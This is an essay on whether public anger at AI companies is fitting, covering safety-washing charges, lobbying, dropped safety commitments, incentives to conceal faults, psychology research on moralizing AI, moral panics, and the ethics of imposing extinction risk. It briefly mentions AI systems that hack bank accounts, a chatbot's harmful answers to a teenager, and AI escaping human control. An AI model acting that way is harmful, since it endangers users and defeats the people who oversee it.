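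So a company that compared two safeguards might anger some people who would have accepted either one, but the evidence that this would happen with AI is weak. A more common complaint is probably that the chatbot should not have been released to anyone yet, which is what many people mean when they say that AI companies are "experimenting on the public." Dietvorst and his colleagues would count that as an objection to the policy, and a better experiment would not remove it.

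### What critics say about AI companies' safety work

These experiments help explain why safety work can attract suspicion, but they can't show whether the suspicion is right in a particular case. *Safety-washing* is the charge that a company's safety practices exist mainly to improve its image. Geoffrey Miller, who wants the public to stigmatize the industry, calls safety jobs at AI companies "performative safety-washing and PR".

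Other critics think the warnings are marketing, since a product that could threaten the world must be impressive. The charge dates back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it to produce deceptive text. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in responsible disclosure, while some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Both explanations fit what it did, and that finding doesn't show that the worry was insincere.

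Mark Zuckerberg of Meta evidently does not think that fear sells. In August 2026 he published an optimistic 6,500-word essay, in which he said he was surprised that talk from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) treats that optimism as marketing too, an attempt to fix public anger with better messaging. If both warnings and reassurance count as marketing, nothing an executive says can count against the charge of marketing. A company's sacrifices are better evidence. If it delays a profitable product or turns down a contract because of a danger it has described, it probably believes in the danger.

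Also in August, the consumer group Public Citizen accused AI companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy, saying they had blocked regulation and were now warning about cyberattacks (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). Lobbying leaves records, so this charge is easier to check than one about motives.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", attacked the companies from the other side. When their leaders called for a slowdown in September, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Sacks thought companies should pay for the harm their products did, through product liability, but should not need anyone's approval to release them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

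### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he proposed a law for companies building the most advanced models. It would require them to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs, and it would let the government block training that it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build its successors. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

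Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a term for an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Some people on the left share the worry, though they want more regulation than Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

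Parts of the plan could serve Anthropic's interests. A large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and officials with the power to block training could use it to protect the companies they already know. If Anthropic's staff helped write the tests, they might write ones that Anthropic would pass. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would restrict whichever company had the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic, and give competitors time to catch up.

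Sacks's question about permission also deserves an answer, since 14 days is much shorter than 60. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone falls behind competitors that don't, so it can sincerely want a rule for everyone without following it alone. Similarly, a business owner who votes for higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for not sending the government extra money. But the comparison works only for companies that support such rules when legislators propose them.

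### Lobbying and broken commitments

OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed at best. In May 2023 its head, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It argued that the federal government should make such rules and that differing state laws would slow innovation.

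Preferring federal rules is respectable, but it is also convenient when Congress is not passing any. Public Citizen's charge therefore has some support in OpenAI's case, but it fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53, the state's next attempt. Someone who accuses "the industry" of blocking regulation is blaming Anthropic partly for what OpenAI did.

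Anthropic is more open to criticism over its own promises. In 2023 it committed to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

OpenAI has weakened commitments too. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, saying that it was spreading the work across its other research groups. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share of computing power, and some employees who left criticized the company publicly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its safeguards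 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Anthropic's explanation may well be correct, but competition was no surprise in 2026, since the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals. Its promise was valuable because it seemed to hold even if they carried on. This fits Jordan and her colleagues' idea of a false signal, because people trusted Anthropic more for a promise that turned out to depend on what others did. They have reason to feel misled, even if nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead them and dropping the promise was the right decision.

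That complaint about a broken commitment is warranted, but it doesn't show that the company's safety work is fake, which is what safety-washing means. Researchers can do useful tests at a company that has abandoned a promise, and those tests should be judged by what they find. Critics who treat every weakened commitment as proof of bad faith also give other companies a reason to promise nothing, since a company that never promised to stop training can't break its word by continuing.

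### When anger makes hiding pay

The same problem arises when a company finds a fault. Suppose telling the public about the chatbot's dangerous answers would cost the company 10, in lost customers and bad publicity. If it hides the fault and somebody exposes it, the cost is 40. A company that cares only about its own costs will compare 10 with 40 multiplied by the chance of exposure. The two are equal at a 25% chance, so the company will hide the fault whenever the chance is lower.

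Now suppose that people react to the announcement with outrage, which doubles the company's loss from disclosure to 20. Hiding is then in the company's interest whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the chance is 40%, the outrage leads a company that would have told the truth to conceal a danger to its users.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on keeping the penalty for being caught at 40. If outrage also doubled that penalty, to 80, the threshold would return to 25%. Anger therefore discourages disclosure only when it raises the penalty for owning up proportionally more than the penalty for being caught. People who want companies to be honest can be angry about a fault, as long as they are much angrier about a cover-up.

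The example also leaves out legal duties to report. Where the law requires disclosure, hiding a fault brings an extra penalty, though not always a large one. In 2014 regulators fined General Motors $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. The fine was the maximum, but small for a company of GM's size. The example also omits the consciences of the staff, the chance that one of them tells a journalist, and the further harm the fault does while hidden, all of which make hiding it less attractive.

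A company can also avoid the choice between disclosing faults and hiding them by never looking for them. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment on the AI that hacked bank accounts, participants still held the company largely responsible when it had skipped the tests. But Viscusi's mock jurors were far more lenient toward the carmaker that had not analyzed the risk than toward those that had analyzed it and gone ahead.

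Viscusi thinks American carmakers learned to avoid writing detailed studies of risks and costs, because juries punished them for the ones they wrote in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2014, GM was telling its staff to avoid the word "defect". Its managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to do something that everyone knew nobody would do. GM's own 315-page investigation of the ignition switch mentioned no safety study of the switch. Viscusi has no document showing that GM gave up such studies because of the verdicts, and the company could have developed these bad habits for other reasons. But the verdicts gave GM a reason not to write safety studies, since lawyers could use them against it in court.

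## The view that much of the anger is mismoralized

Some psychologists suspect that many people first feel that AI is wrong and then look for reasons, so the reasons they give did not produce their anger. This mistake is less obvious than shunning a neighbor for working as an accountant at OpenAI, and the psychologists suspect it is much more common. Other writers reach a similar conclusion from history, since earlier generations also condemned new technologies that now seem harmless.

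The main psychological evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four colleagues. Inzlicht is a professor of psychology at the University of Toronto, and Oldemburgo de Mello was his doctoral student. The team wanted to know why people resist AI even when it would help them.

### Headlines and surveys

The researchers first looked for moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They analyzed 69,890 headlines, according to Inzlicht's summary, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The level of moral language about AI was comparable to the levels for genetically modified (GM) food and vaccines, though higher than both. It rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

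This measures how journalists write about AI. A headline about the Pope calling for ethical AI contains moral language whether or not its readers oppose AI, and a headline about a lawsuit over a teenager's death might too. The comparison with vaccines is also hard to interpret, because many vaccine headlines during the pandemic must have been about supplies and appointments. The result shows that AI had become a moral topic in the news, but not that as many people condemn AI as condemn vaccines.

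In three of the paper's surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright. The paper describes this as few people, which is fair for 6% but less so for 44%.

The researchers then looked for three signs that an opponent's objection was moral. The first was *consequence insensitivity*, or saying they would oppose something however great its benefits or small its harms. The second was *quantity insensitivity*, or thinking that a little of it is as wrong as a lot. The third was *universalism*, or believing that it is wrong everywhere, even in a society that accepts it. Someone who opposes AI art only because it wastes electricity should show none of these signs. For example, she should object less if the electricity came from a wind farm, and less to one picture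 than to a million.

Most opponents showed these signs. One of the co-authors, Yoel Inbar, had found something similar for GM food in 2016, in a survey with Sydney Scott and Paul Rozin. Of the Americans surveyed, 64% opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents said they would oppose it whatever the balance of risks and benefits.

Most opponents can still be a small share of the public. If just over half of them are absolute in this sense, they make up about 3% of adults where 6% are opposed, and about 22% where 44% are opposed. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, chatbots. This may be because chatbots are the kind of AI most people have tried, and it is harder to be absolute about something you have found useful.

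The questions are also hypothetical. A person who distrusts AI companies may be unable to imagine AI being proved safe, because she would expect the companies to have influenced the proof. Her answer would then be a prediction about the evidence she would get, though it would look like a refusal to consider evidence. Other respondents may choose the most extreme answer to show how strongly they feel. Even when people mean what they say, refusing to weigh benefits may not be a mistake.

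### One attitude or several

The researchers also tested whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used structural equation models to try to explain the pattern in people's answers by a small number of underlying causes, called *latent factors*. One factor was enough. The model would have needed several if people judged each use on its merits, because someone's view of AI art would then reveal little about her view of AI lawyers. Instead, people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, which the researchers interpret as "a generalized moral sentiment".

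However, people whose answers fit a single factor can still draw careful distinctions. Suppose Ann rates her opposition to chatbots at 2 out of 10 and to romantic companions at 6, while Ben gives 5 and 9. One factor fully describes the difference between them, because Ben is three points more opposed to both. Yet Ann and Ben each think companions are much worse than chatbots. The range from 6% to 44% suggests that real respondents made distinctions too.

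Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, looked at those distinctions directly. They asked Americans about 100 uses of AI and could predict most of the differences in acceptability from five qualities, among them how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural people thought each use was. So the public as a whole does seem to take risks and benefits into account. (It is possible that some people call a use risky because they already disapprove of it.)

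A single factor also does not show what the underlying cause is. It might be a gut feeling that AI is wrong, or equally a considered belief that applies to every use, such as that the companies trained all their models on work they had no right to take. It could also be a bad experience. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports experiments in which a chatbot or a human assistant behaved immorally, and argues that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. Someone who condemns legal AI because a companion chatbot harmed her son is overgeneralizing, but from a real event.

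### Turning down useful help

The researchers' last study is especially valuable because people often don't act on what they say in surveys. The researchers went back to participants from two of the surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a task in which using AI would have benefited them. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a grading task. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization in the earlier survey used AI 42% less. If people with average scores used the AI ten times, those one standard deviation above average, who score higher than about 84% of people, would use it about six times.

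The survey came first, so the participants can't have invented a moral objection to explain what they did in the task. The result also suggests that the moral attitude is stable, at least among those who came back, and that people will give something up for it.

But it remains a correlation. People who rarely use AI may both disapprove of it and be bad at using it, and people who think it makes mistakes would have a practical reason to avoid it. Some may feel that graders should do the grading themselves. The effect also seems smaller than Inzlicht's description suggests. In *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk, he says a meaningful share of opposition is "a conviction that using AI is wrong, full stop". Yet people well above the average for moralization still used the AI more than half as much as average scorers did. Some of them may have refused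 entirely while others used it freely, but one would expect less use overall if most of them held such a conviction.

### Whether the reasons come afterwards

When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, the moralizers usually gave practical reasons. This is the most interesting finding for anyone who thinks the anger is mismoralized. If someone says that no benefit or reduction in harm would change her mind, and then says she objects because AI uses too much water, the two statements conflict, because if water were really her reason, a data center that used none should make a difference to her.

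Inzlicht illustrates the point with a colleague who refuses to use AI, saying it uses up all the water. When he sends her an article arguing that the amounts are small, she objects to hallucinations, the false statements that AI models sometimes present as fact. When he tells her that accuracy has improved dramatically, she says that the struggle of doing the work oneself is the point. Inzlicht thinks people like her are probably expressing a feeling rather than reasoning.

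The idea has a long history in psychology. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and then look for arguments to defend them. In his best-known example, people condemn a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. They mention the risk of a deformed child, then remember the contraception, and many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is.

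Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, suggest why intellectuals in particular might reason this way about AI. Writers, artists and academics fear for their income and status. Opposing AI also signals to their peers that they are morally serious, and they can repeat arguments from a ready supply of articles and videos. As evidence, the essay notes that data centers existed for decades, but environmental objections surged only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons. It estimates that a typical text query uses 10 to 25 millilitres of water, so one hamburger takes as much water as about 200,000 queries.

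The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI is also the reason data centers are now growing so quickly. Kumar and his colleagues take the long-term environmental worry seriously. They also acknowledge that the people with the most to lose from AI may know the most about what it is damaging, and that company executives have incentives to believe their own hype. They point out that a bad motive for making an argument doesn't refute it. They also list objections they consider much stronger, including loss of skills, mass unemployment, unchecked power for whoever controls AI, and human extinction.

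Switching between reasons is not always a bad sign either. If Inzlicht's colleague has three separate reasons for refusing to use AI, she still has two after giving one up, but she should be less sure. If she was 90% sure before Inzlicht answered her point about water and is still 90% sure afterwards, water was probably never one of her reasons. If her confidence falls to 70%, she is reasoning normally. An experiment could test this directly by measuring how sure people are before and after their objections are answered.

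The researchers seem to have become more careful about this. In the early version in which chatbots were the exception, they wrote that their results supported the idea that moral attitudes "emerge first, shaping later rationalizations". In the abstract of the newest version, they say only that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature", a claim the evidence supports well.

None of this shows that the resistance is mismoralized in Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik's sense, because a survey of what people feel can't establish that nobody could justify the resistance. An illustrator may be right to be furious that a company used her drawings without asking, even if she was furious before she could say why.

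### What Inzlicht and Oldemburgo de Mello recommend

The two researchers draw different lessons from the same data. When a reader asked whether it is always wrong to moralize, Inzlicht replied that he had come to believe people should moralize as little as possible. When they do, he thinks their judgements should depend on consequences and change with the evidence. He accepts that morality also needs some rules that don't depend on consequences, but thinks such rules can easily lead people astray. His example is the belief, common in many countries, that homosexuality is an abomination. People who hold it as an absolute rule can't be persuaded otherwise by anything anyone says.

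Inzlicht's position is milder than his jokes about critics suggest. In *What Worries Me About AI and What Doesn't* (2025), he calls much skepticism about AI overblown but says he doesn't believe all the hype either and has legitimate concerns of his own. He also co-wrote *Against Frictionless AI*, which argues that AI could take the value out of thinking, writing and social life by removing the effort, according to the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026). That argument is close to the last objection of the colleague in his story, so he evidently sees some substance in that objection.

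This view depends heavily on the premise that AI is "normal technology", which many critics would reject. Inzlicht calls it that, despite all the hype and doom, in his newsletter introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). If he is right, refusing ever to use AI seems as odd as refusing ever to use spreadsheets. People who think AI may escape human control would say he has assumed the point in dispute, and in September several heads of AI companies were worried enough to call for a slowdown.

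Oldemburgo de Mello wants people who moralize AI to stay fully engaged, and says she is not asking anyone to stop moralizing it. She compares this with politics, where some of the most extreme people also know the most and are more likely to correct the other side's misinformation. She argues that AI companies have money and lobbyists while their moral critics have little power, and that officials can easily dismiss a critic who gets the facts wrong. In her view, critics therefore need to be accurate to be taken seriously, and society should build norms and institutions that strengthen serious criticism. She also thinks good regulation depends on people asking the right questions and doing the research, which won't happen if the critics walk away.

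One reader objected that her studies don't show whether keeping critics in the conversation is harder than making companies put responsibility ahead of profit. That is correct, and her advice rests more on her judgement about politics than on her data. It is still good advice for an angry person who wants results, because it works whether or not the anger is justified. For example, OpenAI can dismiss an exaggerated complaint about water more easily than an accurate one about a chatbot's safeguards.

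In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (August 2026), Oldemburgo de Mello considers whether absolute opposition to AI is reasonable. Inzlicht writes in his introduction that she agrees it could be, and then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. He adds that she doesn't spare him.

### Moral panics

The other part of the case for this view is that people have felt this way before and been wrong. A *moral panic* is a burst of public hostility toward a group or practice that is out of proportion to the threat. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Over Easter 1964, some of them fought and broke windows in the seaside town of Clacton. The damage came to about £500, but national newspapers wrote of a "day of terror".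 Police, magistrates and politicians then treated the youths as a threat to society, and Cohen argued that the attention helped cause further trouble. He called the youths *folk devils*, people who come to stand for everything that is going wrong.

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five indicators of a moral panic. The polls and protests of 2026 allow a rough comparison between these indicators and the public reaction to AI.

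| Indicator | What it means | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | Many people worry about the group or practice | 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited |
| Hostility | People see those responsible as enemies | Present among protesters, but 65% of Americans don't know who Sam Altman is |
| Consensus | A substantial part of society agrees that the threat is serious | 57% say AI is bad for society, 42% say good |
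| Disproportion | The alarm is greater than the danger | Depends on the danger |
| Volatility | The alarm appears suddenly and fades quickly | One poll shifted within a month, but concern has grown since 2021 |

Alarm about AI clearly meets the first indicator, and arguably the third. The evidence on hostility and volatility is mixed. But justified alarm could meet all four of these, as public anger at a company that had poisoned a river probably would. Disproportion is what makes alarm a panic, and nobody can judge it without knowing how large the danger is. The danger from the water used by a chatbot query can be estimated, and alarm about it does look disproportionate, but there is no agreed figure for the risk of human extinction. Calling fear of extinction a panic therefore assumes that the risk is small, so the label can't be used as evidence that it is.

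Cohen knew that people would misuse the term. In a later edition of his book, he wrote that calling something a moral panic doesn't imply that it doesn't exist. Youths did break windows in Clacton, for example.

### Earlier alarms about technology

The psychologist Amy Orben examined the history of such fears in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is a 1941 study in which an American doctor judged more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology, usually because of its effects on the young. Politicians ask scientists to investigate. The scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can reach an answer, a newer technology arrives and people become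 alarmed about that instead.

Several writers place AI in this sequence. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* points out that Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, later warned about AI. Harris had wrongly claimed in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody worried this way about the bicycle. In the 1890s, some doctors warned women that cycling would give them a permanently strained "bicycle face". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* cites the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who said in June 2022 that one of the company's AI systems had come to life. Millions of people first tried ChatGPT a few months later with his story in the background.

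The best version of this argument is that if most past alarms over novels, radio, comics, television and video games were exaggerated, a new alarm of the same kind probably is too. That is a good reason to be slow to believe that chatbots are ruining a generation. But Orben drew a different conclusion. She complained that the cycle delays the policies needed to make sure technologies benefit society, which assumes that some technologies need such policies.

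The examples are also a biased sample. People remember and collect the alarms that now seem funny, and they rarely describe a correct warning as a panic. An alarm can also look foolish because people acted on it. Many remember the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000 as hysteria, partly because programmers spent years fixing the software.

The alarm over leaded gasoline was right. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill, some of them hallucinating, after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", and New York City and several other places banned it. The manufacturer suspended sales the following May. In January 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded gasoline, and sales resumed. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the poisoning would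 develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, after it had harmed the brains of millions of children.

The episode had the concern, hostility and sudden rise and fall that Goode and Ben-Yehuda list as indicators of a moral panic. Someone writing in 1930 about technology panics could easily have included it.

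Whether AI is more like radio or more like leaded gasoline probably depends on the accusation. The fear that teenagers are becoming too attached to chatbots resembles the fear about radio dramas. Fears about cyberattacks or loss of control have no close counterpart among the media panics, and radio manufacturers, unlike some AI developers, did not warn that their product might kill everyone. Even for the fear about teenagers, the history of panics is useful mainly until better evidence arrives. Whether the anger of Adam's family is justified depends far more on what ChatGPT told him and what OpenAI knew about the danger than on what people once feared about radio.

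## The view that AI companies have earned the anger

Some of the people who build AI believe that it might kill everyone, and they are still building it. The most serious case for being angry at AI companies starts there, and it doesn't depend on a gut feeling about machines or on any particular scandal. It has four premises:

1. AI companies knowingly put everyone at grave risk.
2. The people at risk have not consented and cannot opt out.
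3. The gains go disproportionately to those who create the risk.
4. Anyone who does this without a good enough justification wrongs the people at risk, and anger is a fitting response to a wrong.

Anger is *fitting* when the angry person is right about what kind of wrong is being done and how serious it is, whether or not the anger does any good. If the premises are true, anger at the companies is fitting unless they can justify what they are doing.

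### When putting people at risk wrongs them

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done something wrong, but it is hard to say what, since he hurt nobody. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers an answer in *Imposing Risk* (2017). If someone hides traps in a wood and a walker happens to miss them all, she is unhurt, but she had fewer safe paths than she thought. Oberdiek counts that as a loss of autonomy, even if she never finds out. If AI could cause human extinction, nobody has a safe path, because even a person who refuses to use ChatGPT and moves to a remote farm would still be at risk.

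The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override it. The right needs exceptions because a complete ban on putting others at risk would rule out most of ordinary life. Every pilot, for example, slightly endangers the people below. In Hansson's view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because all drivers get to travel in return for the danger they pose to each other. Hansson objects to simply subtracting total risks from total benefits, because one person may get the benefits while another bears the risk.

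By that standard, a software engineer in Toronto who uses AI every day has less to complain about than a farmer in Malawi who has never used it, though both would die in the same catastrophe. The companies would have to show that their work benefits the farmer too, and the promise that AI will cure diseases helps show this only if the cures are likely to reach her.

### What Jacob Coxon alleged

The best public evidence that the companies know about the risk came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

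*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get there first because no rival would act as responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he also alleged that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express their fear in private.

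More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and by September 13 the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centers that spring. He also warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

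The replies from his colleagues are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior the employees, the more concerned they were. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

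Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticizes Coxon for producing no documents, naming no bad decisions and proposing no law. That is mostly fair, though Coxon did write that preventing a race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to CTech. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks some of the most extreme views of the risk reached the public because fear attracts attention.

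The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), which describes the resignation as part of an organized campaign by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people worried about AI. He points out that Coxon had links to the movement before he worked at either company, although some of the funding claims are second-hand. He also accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the first post, but paddo reasonably calls that an ordinary press embargo. In any case, Coxon's past can't explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him.

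Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Gizmodo notes that he never claimed to be revealing a secret. He had also been there for only four months, and left two months before he would have received any shares. His testimony is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has been careless, but much better evidence that people at these companies think they may be helping to cause a catastrophe.

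### If the fear is mistaken

Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgement, and nobody has measured the risk, but others in his field have given similar estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is angry at AI companies even though he doubts that systems built on today's language models can become superintelligent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the companies are giving hacking tools to unsupervised AI agents, which could do enormous harm without being superintelligent. He is also appalled that people would keep building something they describe as a possible mass killer.

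His second complaint holds even if the fear is mistaken. Someone who fires into a crowd, thinking there is a one in ten chance that the gun is loaded, has acted terribly even if it turns out to be empty. But a person is reckless in this way only if they believe there is a serious risk. Hubinger's estimate doesn't show that an executive at another company is reckless in this way if she sincerely thinks the danger is negligible. Critics would have to show that she ignored good evidence, which is a different accusation.

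### Consent and gains

The premise about consent is the easiest to defend. Someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of service has not agreed to a risk of extinction on behalf of her neighbors. Amodei himself seems uneasy about this. He told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", according to Fortune. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he said no one had.

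A defender could answer that voters rarely consent to risks one by one. They elect governments, and governments have allowed the companies to continue. This argument is fairly strong for a nuclear power station, which needs a license before it opens and whose neighbors can object at a hearing. AI in the United States is a harder case, because the government's framework for reviewing new models was still voluntary in September and the farmer in Malawi can't vote in American elections.

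The premise about gains is weaker, because innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies had captured about 2% of the social value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. Anthropic's founders and staff stood to become very rich, as the company was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But if AI follows the pattern of earlier innovations, the public will get most of the gains.

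The premise is still true of individuals. An early employee of Anthropic may gain millions of dollars and the farmer may gain nothing, though they run the same risk of extinction. Unlike the owner of a factory that poisons somebody else's river, the employee shares the danger she helps create. That suggests she is sincere, but it doesn't give her permission to endanger others, just as a drunk driver's risk to himself doesn't excuse the risk to other people.

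### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Doctors give millions of healthy people vaccines that will seriously harm a few of them, and almost everyone thinks the doctors are right to do so. Societies also accept cars, which kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. AI companies can argue that the expected benefits of their products, including new medicines and cheaper expertise, also exceed the dangers.

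The comparison shows that imposing a risk without everyone's consent can be acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that this particular risk is acceptable. An American's chance of dying on the roads over ten years is roughly 1 in 850, so a 10% chance of extinction is about 85 times as large. Regulators also test vaccines before the public gets them, patients can usually refuse, and many countries compensate those who are injured. Drivers need licenses and insurance. People trust these arrangements partly because somebody other than the manufacturer checks the figures.

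The companies also have to justify building AI at their present speed, which is harder than justifying building it at all. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean 400 million fewer expected deaths. Even on the absurdly generous assumption that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, waiting would save more lives than it lost, because about 60 million people die each year, or 300 million over five years.

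If waiting cut the risk only to 9%, it would save 80 million lives, and someone who expected miraculous cures could reasonably refuse to wait, as could a patient who will die within five years without a new drug. The disagreement is largely about how much safer a delay would make AI, which nobody knows. But some of the people developing AI are among the most confident that a delay would help. In July, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

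Newport adds that people could have most of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous systems. He thinks the companies could stop building unsupervised agents with hacking tools and lose almost no revenue. That is probably too optimistic, because customers will pay for agents that can work alone for long periods. Still, a company can't use the benefits of its safer products to justify building these agents.

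### "Others would build it anyway"

The companies' main defense is that the risk would exist even without them. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of the technology. In June he told ABC News that countries and AI companies would all have to agree to a pause (Good Morning America, 2026). Altman made the same argument in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. In 2021 a group of its staff left to start Anthropic, which presented itself as the more careful company.

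The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did such work, but says someone equally competent would have taken the job if he had refused.

Glover also imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans, so each has obviously harmed someone. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for his share of the total harm, however little he took from each villager. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't excuse itself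 by saying it is only one of several.

The bean example doesn't settle the matter when another bandit would have taken whatever this one left, because refusing might then change nothing. How far this helps an AI company depends on which of three claims it is making. The first two follow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses. The company could justify its act by saying it was the right thing to do, or it could offer an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but denying that it is to blame. The third claim is more modest: the company deserves some blame, but less than it would otherwise.

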